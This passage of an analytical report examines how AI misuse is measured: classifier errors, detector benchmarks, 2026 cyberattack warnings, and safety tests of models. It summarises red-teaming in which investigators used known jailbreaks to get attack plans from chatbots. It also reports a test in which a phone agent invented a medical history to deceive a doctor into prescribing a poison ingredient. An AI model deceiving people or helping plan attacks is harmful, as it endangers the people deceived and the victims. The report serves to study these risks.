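Providers also decide what counts as harmful, and mostly automatic systems look for violations of their rules. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers built from versions of Claude, along with image matching and user reports. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists a similar combination that includes human review. Misuse that these systems don't detect isn't counted in any of the totals.

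| Source | Who is in the sample | Who is missing | Who or what decided what was harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpGuard | Users of servers with readable prompts, mostly hobby projects | Users of secured servers and private computers | UpGuard's researchers |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | OpenRouter customers who agreed to share data | Customers who declined; people who host their own models | Nobody; a classifier recorded only the subject |
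| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors testing models in 2023 | People who wanted privacy; most everyday users | OpenAI's moderation tool |
| WildChat | People who shared chats in return for free access | People who wanted privacy; most ChatGPT users | Two automatic classifiers |
| Anthropic | Accounts that Anthropic caught | Undetected misuse; all use outside its services | Anthropic's rules, classifiers and reviews |
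| OpenAI | Abuse material that OpenAI found | Undetected misuse; all use outside its services | OpenAI's rules, automatic systems and reviewers |

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so any large study of misuse needs a classifier. Two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of harmful conversations the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations it does not flag, so a specificity of 99 percent means it flags 1 percent of harmless conversations.

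The conversations it flags are a mixture of harmful ones it caught and harmless ones it flagged by mistake:

*observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)*

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

*true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 99.5 percent flags 1 percent of conversations. The estimated true rate is 0.005 / 0.795, or about 0.63 percent. In 100,000 conversations, about 629 would be harmful and the classifier would catch 503 of them. It would also flag 497 harmless ones, so almost half of the 1,000 flags would be wrong.

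If the specificity is 99 percent instead, the estimate falls to zero, because the classifier would flag 1,000 of 100,000 conversations even if all were harmless. Sensitivity matters much less. With specificity held at 99.5 percent, raising sensitivity from 60 to 95 percent only lowers the estimate from 0.84 to 0.53 percent.

When misuse is rare, a study needs to measure very precisely how often its classifier flags harmless conversations. OpenAI makes the same point about signs of mental distress, comparing them to a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test for such a disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

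### How often misuse detectors are wrong

Published tests suggest that detectors are too error-prone for measuring the share of use that is misuse. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested commercial detectors and general-purpose models on 990 plainly worded requests and more than 5,000 disguised ones. GPT-4, simply asked to judge whether a request was harmful, had the best overall score. It caught about 87 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the harmless ones (±0.8 percentage points). Several specialised products did far worse, and one missed almost every plainly worded harmful request.

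An error rate of 1.5 percent may be acceptable for a filter, but it makes an estimate of the misuse rate very uncertain. If GPT-4 flagged 2 percent of real conversations, correcting for its errors would give a true rate of about 0.6 percent, with a margin of error from zero to 1.5 percent.

Sensitivity also varies by subject. GPT-4 caught every plainly worded request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but 70 percent of those about disinformation and 30 percent of those for expert advice. A study that applied one average sensitivity to every subject would therefore misjudge how much of the misuse falls under each, even if its total happened to be right. The models in this test are old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. Mariaccia and colleagues could not test the main AI companies' own monitoring systems.

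Their test also covered only single messages, and a careful user can split a harmful task into several requests that each look harmless. Someone counting harmful messages might then find none, while someone counting harmful conversations would find one. Both could miss the task if the user spread the requests over several accounts.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested detectors on tasks of this kind, each split into three to thirteen requests. The detectors read conversations between a user and an AI agent. When allowed to flag up to 10 percent of the harmless conversations, most detectors caught between 78 and 96 percent of the harmful ones.

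The detectors were much worse at identifying where the harm occurred. The first flag fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task in only 14 to 50 percent of harmful conversations. Most of the other flags came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. Early flags are mainly a problem for a company that wants to interrupt the agent at the right moment, but they also suggest that detectors sometimes reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. The researchers inspected 21 early flags and found one that came before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation.

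Refusals caused further errors. Pramod and colleagues altered copies of the harmful conversations so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. Most of the models they used as detectors still flagged between 28 and 48 percent of these copies. They count those flags as mistakes because the agent did nothing harmful. Whether the flags are mistakes in a misuse rate depends on what the rate counts. A refused request belongs in a count of attempts but not in a count of harmful tasks the model carried out, so a detector that flags a third of refusals gives an inaccurate count of both.

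Letting the detector wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless conversations makes sense for a company whose staff can review the flags, but not for estimating what share of conversations are harmful. If 0.63 percent of real conversations were harmful and the detector caught 95 percent of them, about 94 percent of its flags would be false. The results also may not carry over to real conversations, because a single model wrote nearly all of the agents' replies and simulated the output of their tools.

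### What can be known about private use

No study gives a misuse rate for privately run models, because researchers know neither how much misuse occurs nor how much the models are used overall. Michigan Public found only anecdotal evidence of what people do with altered models. Better classifiers won't help if researchers have no text to classify. Download counts don't show total use, since one download may serve thousands of people or none.

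It is still possible to work out limits. Suppose researchers can see a share *v* of all use, and a share *r* of what they see is misuse. The overall rate must then lie between two values:

*lowest = v × r*

*highest = v × r + (1 − v)*

The lowest possible rate of misuse assumes that none of the hidden use is misuse, and the highest assumes that all of it is. If researchers could see 10 percent of use and found that 1 percent of that use was misuse, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 90.1 percent. The true rate is certain to fall within this range, but the range is so wide that it is almost useless.

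Narrowing the range of estimates requires assuming how private users differ from visible ones. People who expect a refusal or a report to the police have a reason to run a model privately. So do hospitals with confidential records, companies protecting their code and hobbyists who enjoy running their own machines. The misuse rate among customers of a hosting service could therefore be higher or lower than the rate among private users. Even the rate among hosting customers isn't available yet, although a company like OpenRouter could estimate it by adding a misuse category to its classifier and checking a sample by hand.

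Firm lower limits on misuse are possible for small groups. In UpGuard's survey of exposed llama.cpp servers, the limit was 0.5 percent of servers, and reading the other servers could only have raised it. But the owners had left these servers open to strangers, so the limit doesn't apply to people who run models on laptops.

A useful upper limit would be harder to get. If 3,000 randomly chosen private users let researchers inspect all their requests, and none had misused a model, the rule of three would put the share of misusers below 0.1 percent. But researchers have no list of private users to sample from, and many users would refuse to take part. If a fifth refused, the upper limit would rise to about 20 percent, because all of those who refused might have misused a model.

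## Whether misuse is rising

Nobody has measured the misuse rate, the share of use that is harmful, so there is no direct way to tell whether it has changed. In the last months of 2026, security agencies in Britain and the United States warned that attackers were using AI more often, and reports of data breaches in Japan rose steeply. But the available figures count attacks, breaches or news stories, and any of these can grow while the misuse rate stays the same.

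### More cases, a larger share or a higher rate

People who say misuse is rising may mean that there are more cases, that AI plays a part in a larger share of crime, or that a larger share of AI use is harmful. Each of these can be true without the others.

Suppose attackers break into 1,000 networks a month and use a language model in 50 of the break-ins. A year later there are still 1,000 break-ins a month, but attackers use a model in 300 of them. AI-assisted cases have risen sixfold, from 5 to 30 percent of all break-ins, but the number of victims is the same because the attackers have only changed their tools. If total use of language models grew tenfold over the same year, the rate of misuse per use fell by 40 percent.

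A police force needs to know the number of crimes to decide how many investigators to hire, but determining whether models are attracting a worse mix of users requires the misuse rate.

### How a count can triple while the misuse rate stays the same

The number of cases on record depends on four things:

*recorded cases = uses × misuse rate × chance of detection × chance of reporting*

Detection here means somebody notices the misuse and recognises that a model was involved. Reporting means the case then reaches whoever keeps the count, such as a police force, a regulator or the editors of a database.

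Suppose people use models 10 million times in a year and one use in 10,000 is misuse, for a total of 1,000 misuses. If investigators detect 10 percent of these and report half of the ones they detect, they report 50 cases. The next year, use doubles to 20 million and the detection rate rises to 15 percent. Investigators then detect 300 of 2,000 misuses and report 150. Reported cases have tripled, although misuse has only doubled and its rate is still one in 10,000 uses.

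Working backwards from a count to the misuse rate means dividing by the growth in everything else:

*growth in misuse rate = growth in recorded cases / (growth in uses × growth in detection × growth in reporting)*

Anthropic issued about 7.9 times as many bans in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. If use of Claude doubled over that time and Anthropic became four times as likely to catch a violation, the rate of violations hardly changed. If use and detection both stayed flat, the rate rose almost eightfold. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic doesn't publish the number of accounts in use.

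Victims' complaints have a similar weakness. The FBI's total of 22,364 complaints mentioning AI covers a single year, so it can't show a trend. Even if the 2026 total is much higher, part of the increase could come from more victims having learned to suspect AI.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

The best evidence of a rise comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), partly because its officials had recently said they were not seeing one. Software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since the summer, but in late September attacks had not yet risen comparably, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin,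 2026) reports that experts had still not seen attackers exploit more flaws to match the number being discovered.

Three weeks later, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, in which three of its officials described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the effects ranged from outages to attackers taking control of systems. The officials linked the rise to attack software originally built for authorised security testing, which attackers were combining with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

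The statements from early and late November could both be right, though they seem to conflict. The earlier one compared the number of flaws with the number of attacks exploiting them, while the later one concerned attacks that used AI. If existing attackers switch to AI tools, AI-assisted attacks can multiply without any increase in the total number of attacks. The agency may also have taken some weeks to recognise a pattern in the incidents organisations were reporting.

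The NCSC's warning is evidence that misuse is rising, but not of how much, because it gave no figures. The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Attacks could still rise sharply, because automation can let attackers use a familiar method on many more targets.

CISA, the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency, makes this argument in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), writing that the tools change neither the attackers' techniques nor the flaws they target, but let them attack more organisations in more ways. Two campaigns show the scale. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports Microsoft's finding that a group aligned with the Chinese state used the attack software ARTEX in a campaign that tried to sign in to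 cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. Vapor Panda, the espionage group that CrowdStrike investigated, planted malware at nine of its more than 200 targets, or less than 5 percent.

Such campaigns make it important to know what a total counts. If a group that used to try 20 organisations a month now tries 200, the number of targeted organisations rises tenfold without any new criminals. The number of successful break-ins could rise by much less if the software tries many poorly chosen targets. The group would also send far more requests to its model, raising the misuse rate per request but not per user.

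The American warnings are no more precise than the British one. CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, according to *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). The Hacker News points out that CISA did not distinguish attempted break-ins from successful ones.

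The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, dates AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure to "at least October 2026". The bureau had already traced criminal use of ARTEX to August, so such attacks began before October. The announcement gives no count, and Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI named no victims or suspects and announced no arrests.

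The only actual count is of software. ARTEX came out in July, and its code disappeared from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse. The Hacker News cites a search of internet crawl data that found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the code came down, about 160 a day, so removing the original did not stop copies from spreading. The total is not an estimate of the number of attackers, because security researchers and professional testers also run the software and the search covered only panels left visible by their owners.

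Detection probably improved over the same months. Martin reports that the NCSC described the tools as noisy, meaning that they produce bursts of activity that defenders can easily notice. In its alert of 13 November, the FBI then told investigators which traces ARTEX leaves. An analyst who might have recorded those traces as an ordinary break-in in September would have recorded them as an AI-assisted one in late November. The NCSC also warned that future tools may be stealthier. If so, recorded cases could fall while attacks continued to grow.

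Even so, some of the rise was probably real. Three agencies that respond to or investigate incidents reported the same tools in use over the same months, and the growth in ARTEX installations fits their accounts. The agencies share intelligence, so their warnings are not fully independent, but their evidence supports an increase in AI-assisted attacks and probably in the share of attacks that use AI. None of them estimated how much harmless use the same models had, which is needed to calculate a misuse rate.

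### Japan's breach reports

The most striking figures come from Japan, where companies must report a breach of personal information to the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) states that the Commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 in each month from April to June.

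These periods differ in length, so reports per day are a better comparison. The October figure is 830 reports in 16 days, or about 52 a day. Two hundred reports in a 30-day month would be 6.7 a day, so the daily rate rose at least 7.8-fold. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) adds figures for September and for the previous fiscal year, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026.

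| Period | Breach reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2025 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| Each month, April to June 2026 | Fewer than 200 | Fewer than 6.7 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The other totals narrow the range. The Commission received 2,094 reports between 1 April and 16 October. Subtracting those for September and October leaves 961 for April through August. According to *Double Trouble*, the monthly number passed 200 in July and kept rising, so July and August should each have had between 200 and 303. That leaves between 355 and 561 for April through June, or roughly 4 to 6 a day. The increase was therefore probably between eightfold and thirteenfold.

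Better detection and reporting could explain some of this rise, but only up to the point where every breach is detected and reported. For these two factors to explain the whole eightfold rise, no more than one breach in eight could have reached the Commission in the spring. That is possible, since many companies never notice a breach, but if the share was close to one in eight, nearly every breach would have had to reach the Commission by October. Companies are also legally required to report breaches, so a sudden change in their honesty is a less likely explanation than it would be if reporting were voluntary.

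A bigger problem is that one attack can lead to many reports. Many companies keep customers' data with outside providers, so a break-in at one provider can expose the data of all its clients. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a 13 November attack on KARTE, a service run by Plaid, that caused breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each filed its own report, that attack alone would have produced more reports than the Commission received from April to mid-October.

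The same article cites a private survey by MM Research Institute, which found 237 breach cases in November. The survey evidently doesn't count every affected client, because those in the KARTE attack alone would exceed that total. Fifty-two cases were at providers of cloud services for businesses, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer. This suggests that attackers were hitting more shared providers, which would make the Commission's count rise faster than the number of attacks. How much of October's jump came from such providers is unknown.

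The number of people affected, 260 million, is even easier to misread. It is about twice Japan's population and, Xinhua reports, includes many people more than once. The number of breaches may be too low, because the Commission's figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms. The Commission had never released preliminary figures like these before, so later corrections are possible.

Nobody has published a count of how many of these breaches involved AI. *Double Trouble* states that many of them "are thought to be" the work of attackers with AI tools, but cites no investigation of individual cases, and Xinhua's report doesn't mention AI. The timing fits the British warning, but it also fits a surge in newly published software flaws, which attackers could exploit with or without a model. So although the Japanese figures are strong evidence that more companies suffered breaches, we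 can infer little from them about the share of attacks that used AI.

### Why "Black October" was not a wave of attacks

That surge became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, traces the term to a rush of announcements about critical flaws in widely used software. An announcement means only that someone has found a flaw and told the software's maker or the public, though the name suggests a series of disasters.

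To harm someone through a flaw, an attacker still has to write code that exploits it, get that code to a machine that lacks the fix, and then misuse the access. Lambert gives the example of Epoch AI, a research group that used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still have had to bring people to the page.

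Many of the people finding flaws are defenders. Horne said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. The British government's trial of AI on its own networks found hundreds of potential problems. If companies use AI to find and repair flaws before criminals find them, the number of announcements rises even though the risk falls.

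Announcements can still lead to attacks. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the weakness was, and organisations that are slow to install it remain exposed. According to the NCSC, even hackers linked to foreign states often get in through flaws that already have a fix. A rush of announcements could therefore increase break-ins even if only defenders were using AI.

The disruption that autumn is also a poor measure of attacks. Johnson writes that some American outages appear to have resulted partly from organisations hurrying to install fixes. Skinner reports that officials attributed most of the disruption to Microsoft's services and federal agencies to technical problems, although the Department of Agriculture reported a security incident. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that some security firms couldn't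 keep up with demand and that AI was cited as the cause, though not all firms agreed. Demand for security staff would rise after a wave of either attacks or urgent repairs.

### Open and closed models in the same totals

None of these trend figures separates open-weight from closed models. The NCSC named cheap open models and illegally resold access to closed ones together, without saying how many attackers used each. The FBI's December announcement and CISA's bulletin name the attack software but not the models behind it, and the Japanese figures include neither.

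ARTEX works with either kind of model, so knowing that attackers used it doesn't settle the question. Eric Loui of CrowdStrike told a security conference in November that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. According to Johnson, Loui called the safeguards on DeepSeek's older models "easy to overcome" and said an attacker who met a refusal could simply start a new session.

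That account suggests some attackers were using ordinary models that still refused some requests. It doesn't show where those models ran, because an attacker can start a new session on a private machine or on DeepSeek's own service. So even if the number of AI-assisted attacks doubled in the autumn, the share that depended on a model's openness could have risen or fallen.

### Incident databases and their errors

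Incident databases seem to offer a better record because they collect individual events over several years. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news reports about AI and separates incidents, in which AI has led to harm, from hazards, in which it could. A trend in incidents is useful only if the monitor applies that distinction correctly.

The monitor misreported SentinelOne and Censys's study of exposed servers. The OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* states that hackers are exploiting thousands of open models for scams, disinformation and child sexual abuse material, but the researchers concluded only that criminals *could* use these systems in such ways.

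The entry's explanation of its label contains the same mistake. It describes the news article as covering no single discrete incident, and refers to harms that the systems "cause or could cause". But the reason it gives for classifying the study as an incident is "realized harms". The monitor marks both the summary and the explanation as AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's content as its official view.

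One mislabelled entry doesn't establish an error rate for the whole database, but the mistake is easy for any system that classifies news reports to make, because headlines about what hackers can do often resemble headlines about what they have done. As journalists write more about AI, such a database will collect more entries and, if its error rate stays the same, more hazards labelled as incidents. Its entries also vary widely in scale. A study of 175,108 machines counts as one entry, and so would a case of one man stalking one woman.

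Most of the reports of AI-related child sexual abuse material made in 2025 did not concern misuse of a model. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found the material while scanning data for training its models. Those images were already in the data, and nobody had asked a model to make them. The increase of at least fifteenfold therefore came mainly from one company's searches and does not measure growth in AI-generated images.

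A claim about ransomware had weaker evidence. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (2025), a working paper from MIT's business school and a security company, attributed about 80 percent of some 2,800 ransomware attacks to groups using AI. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI, and MIT withdrew the paper. Even with good evidence about the groups, the method would have overstated AI's share of attacks, because it counted all of a group's attacks even if the group had used a chatbot only once, to translate a ransom note.

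### How quickly criminals adopt new tools

Research using the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archives of underground forum posts gives a more cautious picture than the ransomware paper. It has found that criminals have been slow to adopt generative AI. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues finding few advertisements for uncensored models on such forums.

Criminals have good economic reasons to adopt models slowly. Much online crime already relies on ready-made tools, copied scripts and hired help, so a model has to be better or cheaper than methods that work. Someone who buys a finished phishing kit gains little from a program that can write a new one. Forum posts are also limited evidence, because state-backed groups have little reason to discuss their methods there and a criminal who has found a profitable use for a model may keep quiet about it.

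Slow adoption over several years doesn't rule out a sudden rise in 2026. ARTEX packaged the stages of a break-in into one program, so attackers no longer had to work out how to connect a model to their other tools. Applications built on uncensored models seem to have grown fastest once programmers could install a model with a single command. If the main obstacle was that models were hard to use, adoption could stay low for years and then grow within weeks of a convenient tool appearing. Ordinary criminals may still lag behind the groups in the agencies' warnings, which often targeted governments and large organisations.

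### Measuring a change in the misuse rate

A company that hosts models could measure a trend much more easily than it could measure the misuse rate itself. It would take a random sample of conversations every few months and run the same classifier on each sample. If the classifier makes mistakes at a constant rate, most of their effect cancels out when the company compares two periods:

*change in true rate = change in observed rate / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

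The classifier from the earlier example has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 99.5 percent. If it flags 1 percent of conversations in one quarter and 1.2 percent in the next, the true rate of misuse has risen by 0.2 / 0.795, or about 0.25 percentage points, from 0.63 to 0.88 percent. That is a 40 percent increase, twice the increase in flags, because many of the flags in both quarters were false alarms.

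The method fails if the classifier's accuracy changes. A fall in specificity from 99.5 to 99.3 percent would also raise the share of flagged conversations from 1 to 1.2 percent, even if misuse stayed the same. Specificity could fall without any change to the classifier, for instance if more security professionals began using the service and their lawful requests resembled attacks. The company would therefore need people to check a sample of conversations in each period, including some that the classifier had not flagged.

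## What models agree to do under test, and whether it helps

A company that samples its customers' conversations can estimate the misuse rate, which is how often people make harmful requests, whether or not the model complies. In a safety test, researchers write the harmful requests themselves, so they can measure only how often the model complies. A model that carried out every harmful request in a test could still have a misuse rate close to zero if almost all its users wanted help with homework.

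Neither rate measures uplift, which depends on how people would have done without the model:

*uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with other available means*

If 30 percent of people complete a task with a model and 28 percent complete it with a search engine, the uplift is 2 percentage points, even if the model answered every question. Most published tests measure only compliance, meaning whether the model answers, because asking a model a thousand questions is quick and cheap. Measuring uplift takes volunteers, weeks of work and sometimes a laboratory.

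### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports the first results of a compliance test designed specifically for terrorism. The organisation put questions to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Each test consisted of one question in English and one answer. The testers didn't disguise their requests or try again after a refusal.

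The models refused outright in 57 percent of responses. In another 15 percent, they opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the content anyway. A grader that only looked for phrases such as "I can't help" might have counted both as refusals, for a total of 72 percent. About a third of all responses, or roughly three-quarters of those that were not outright refusals, gave help beyond what a web search would easily find.

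Two of the 27 were open-weight models with their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. If every model received the same number of questions, the 25 intact models refused about 61 percent of the time. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found a similar contrast with different prompts, on subjects such as election disinformation and criminal instructions. Unmodified open-weight models complied with 19.2 percent of these prompts on average, and modified ones complied with substantially more.

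The testers worded each request in three ways, keeping the technical content the same: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and as research. Models complied 17 percent of the time when the user admitted wanting to cause harm and 42 percent when the user claimed to be a researcher. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) compares the 42 percent with the share of all responses that contained usable help, 32 percent, which makes the effect of the wording look much smaller than it was.

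An attacker has no reason to admit their purpose, so 42 percent is the better estimate of how often a dishonest user would get help. But some people who say they are researchers are telling the truth, so the figure doesn't count only failures.

The models also refused about 80 percent of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. The overall refusal rate therefore depends on the mix of questions. The same models would refuse about 68 percent of questions in a test where three quarters were about explosives, and about 45 percent where one quarter were.

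Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, concluded that safety among intact models did not depend on whether they were open or closed. Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. The two stripped models and two from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. The benchmark could have missed a moderate difference between intact open and closed models, because it included only four closed models and about 92 responses per model, which gives a compliance rate near 50 percent a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. It does show that an unaltered open-weight model can refuse about as reliably as the best closed ones.

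### Help beyond a web search

To judge whether an answer went beyond a web search, the organisation had an AI agent run equivalent searches and collect what a competent person could find in a comparable time. It then graded the difference between the search results and the model's answer. For questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the answer's accuracy also mattered.

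Comparing a model's answer with what a search turns up is a better measure than a refusal rate, since a model can comply with a request and give a useless answer. But the result depends heavily on how good the search is. A hasty search makes almost any answer look like uplift, even if a more persistent person might have found everything in it. The comparison also doesn't show whether anyone could have used either text.

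Outside researchers told DW they doubted how much this help matters. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, pointed out that would-be attackers can already find bomb-making information fairly easily. Dass expects more attacks to involve AI but doesn't expect AI to make attacks more successful or much more common. Hadley conceded that a determined person will eventually find most information, but argued that models save time and can act as a "bomb-making coach" instead of a manual.

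Hadley's point about coaching is plausible, because a beginner often doesn't know what to ask next or how to correct a mistake. But the benchmark didn't test how much coaching helps, because it used single questions and coaching takes a conversation. Its results are evidence of how readily models provide information.

### Pass marks and persistent testers

Tech Against Terrorism ran a larger test in the autumn, with hundreds of requests and more than 130 models. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), three in five models failed, meaning they scored below 90 out of 100 or gave "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject".

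A strict standard makes sense when one answer could contribute to many deaths. But it also means that a model is more likely to fail the more questions it receives. If a model complies with a share *c* of such requests and the test contains *n* of them, the chance of at least one failure is

*1 − (1 − c)ⁿ*

A model that complies with one request in 200 would have about a 10 percent chance of failing a test with 20 questions and a 63 percent chance of failing one with 200. Many of the three in five models that failed may therefore refuse almost every request.

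The results for models with their safeguards removed are much less sensitive to the pass mark. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that all of them failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, scored 97 before modification and about 3 afterwards. Comparing two versions of the same model gives better evidence of what removing safeguards does than comparing different models. The score measures willingness to answer, though, and a small model that answers everything can still give bad advice. The organisation that ran the tests found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot.

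Persistent testers can also get closed services to help plan attacks. In April 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned each service a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid to plan. Using well-known ways around the safeguards, they obtained plans from all four within 12 hours. They checked the instructions through surveillance, research and consultation with a bomb squad commander.

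The GAO ran each test once and didn't disclose which service produced which plan, so readers can't use the results to rank the four services. It also didn't compare the plans with what the investigators could have planned using a search engine. The companies said they had improved their safeguards since the spring.

A compliance rate can also miss harmful behaviour that nobody requested. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* describes research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which eight of ten chatbots helped users posing as teenagers plan attacks. One of them encouraged violence in seven tests. A compliance rate would not distinguish that chatbot from one that answered reluctantly.

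### Tests of action beyond text

A model that refuses to write about an attack may still agree to do the technical work for one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found this when it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in June 2026.

For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers wrote 30 hacking requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known ways to get around refusals. The testers then gave the model ten tasks that involved building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), each for a vulnerable version of the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. GLM-5.2 never refused these tasks, even though each could run to 300 messages.

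The exploit tasks did not state a malicious purpose, and a professional security tester might request the same work, so carrying them out is not in itself a failure. But attackers can also leave out their purpose, which means GLM-5.2's refusals mainly stop those who state it.

A model that is willing to build an exploit is also not necessarily good at it. In a separate capability test on 41 flaws, GLM-5.2 completed 21 percent of the possible steps towards a fully working attack. Three leading American models, tested with their outer filters switched off, completed between 38 and 57 percent. An attacker might get further with a more capable model that sometimes refuses than with a weaker one that never does.

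In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. The graders measured compliance and counted relevant keywords but didn't check accuracy, so a long, confident and wrong answer could have scored highly.

The comparison also mixes the effects of a model's training with those of the filters around it. CAISI hosted GLM-5.2 itself without extra filters, while the American models had their usual filters on. This fairly compares what someone with a private copy and a customer of a closed service would each encounter, but it doesn't show how Z.AI's own service would respond. CAISI calls its results a lower bound because someone with a private copy can remove the refusals altogether.

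Models have also been tested on more ordinary crimes as agents that operate a phone, reading the screen and then tapping and typing as a person would. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models 50 tasks, including scams, abusive comments and fake reviews, on a real phone with commercial apps. A person approved every step and blocked the last harmful one, such as pressing "send".

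| Model | Type | Tasks refused | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 76% | 6% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | Closed | 20% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 14% | 86% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | Open-weight | 0% | 78% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | Open-weight | 0% | 96% |

The five models completed 68.8 percent of the tasks on average, but that figure represents none of them well. Four completed most of the tasks and GPT-5.4 completed three. GPT-5.4 also refused much more often during the tasks than at the outset. In a larger set of 1,381 instructions, where Sun and colleagues recorded only the first step, GPT-5.4 refused 38 percent. A test of first responses alone would have missed many of GPT-5.4's refusals.

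The open-weight models refused less than the closed ones here, unlike in the terrorism benchmark. Openness may not be the reason, because GUI-Owl is a general model that its developers retrained to operate phones, and that training could have weakened its refusals. When the researchers asked GUI-Owl whether instructions were harmful, it labelled about 69 percent as harmful, but it refused none of the same instructions when given them as tasks.

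Some of the tasks would not count as misuse under this report's definition. Sun and colleagues define misuse as breaking any of a set of Chinese regulations, and about 12 percent of their original examples concern posts that stir up social tension, including ones that flaunt wealth or argue against marriage. The completion rates for fraud are more informative. In a stricter test that compared each step with a recorded example, most models did best on fraud, probably because sending a scam message takes the same taps as sending any other message.

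The study also compared the agents with people, who took an average of 78 seconds per task. GUI-Owl took 58 seconds, AutoGLM-Phone 89, and the closed models between 204 and 320. The uplift is in labour, since a fraudster already knows how to send a message. Saving 20 seconds on one message hardly matters, but an agent can keep working while the fraudster does something else, so even a slow one could increase the number of victims.

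In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a medical history, persuaded an online doctor to issue a prescription, and paid for a drug that could be an ingredient in a poison. The doctor and the purchase were real, but the buyers were researchers. The case is strong evidence that an agent can complete such a purchase, but it doesn't show how often anyone tries.

### Testing uplift with people

The best way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers divide volunteers at random into two groups, give one group access to a model, and set both the same task. With enough volunteers, the groups should be similar in skill and motivation, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model.

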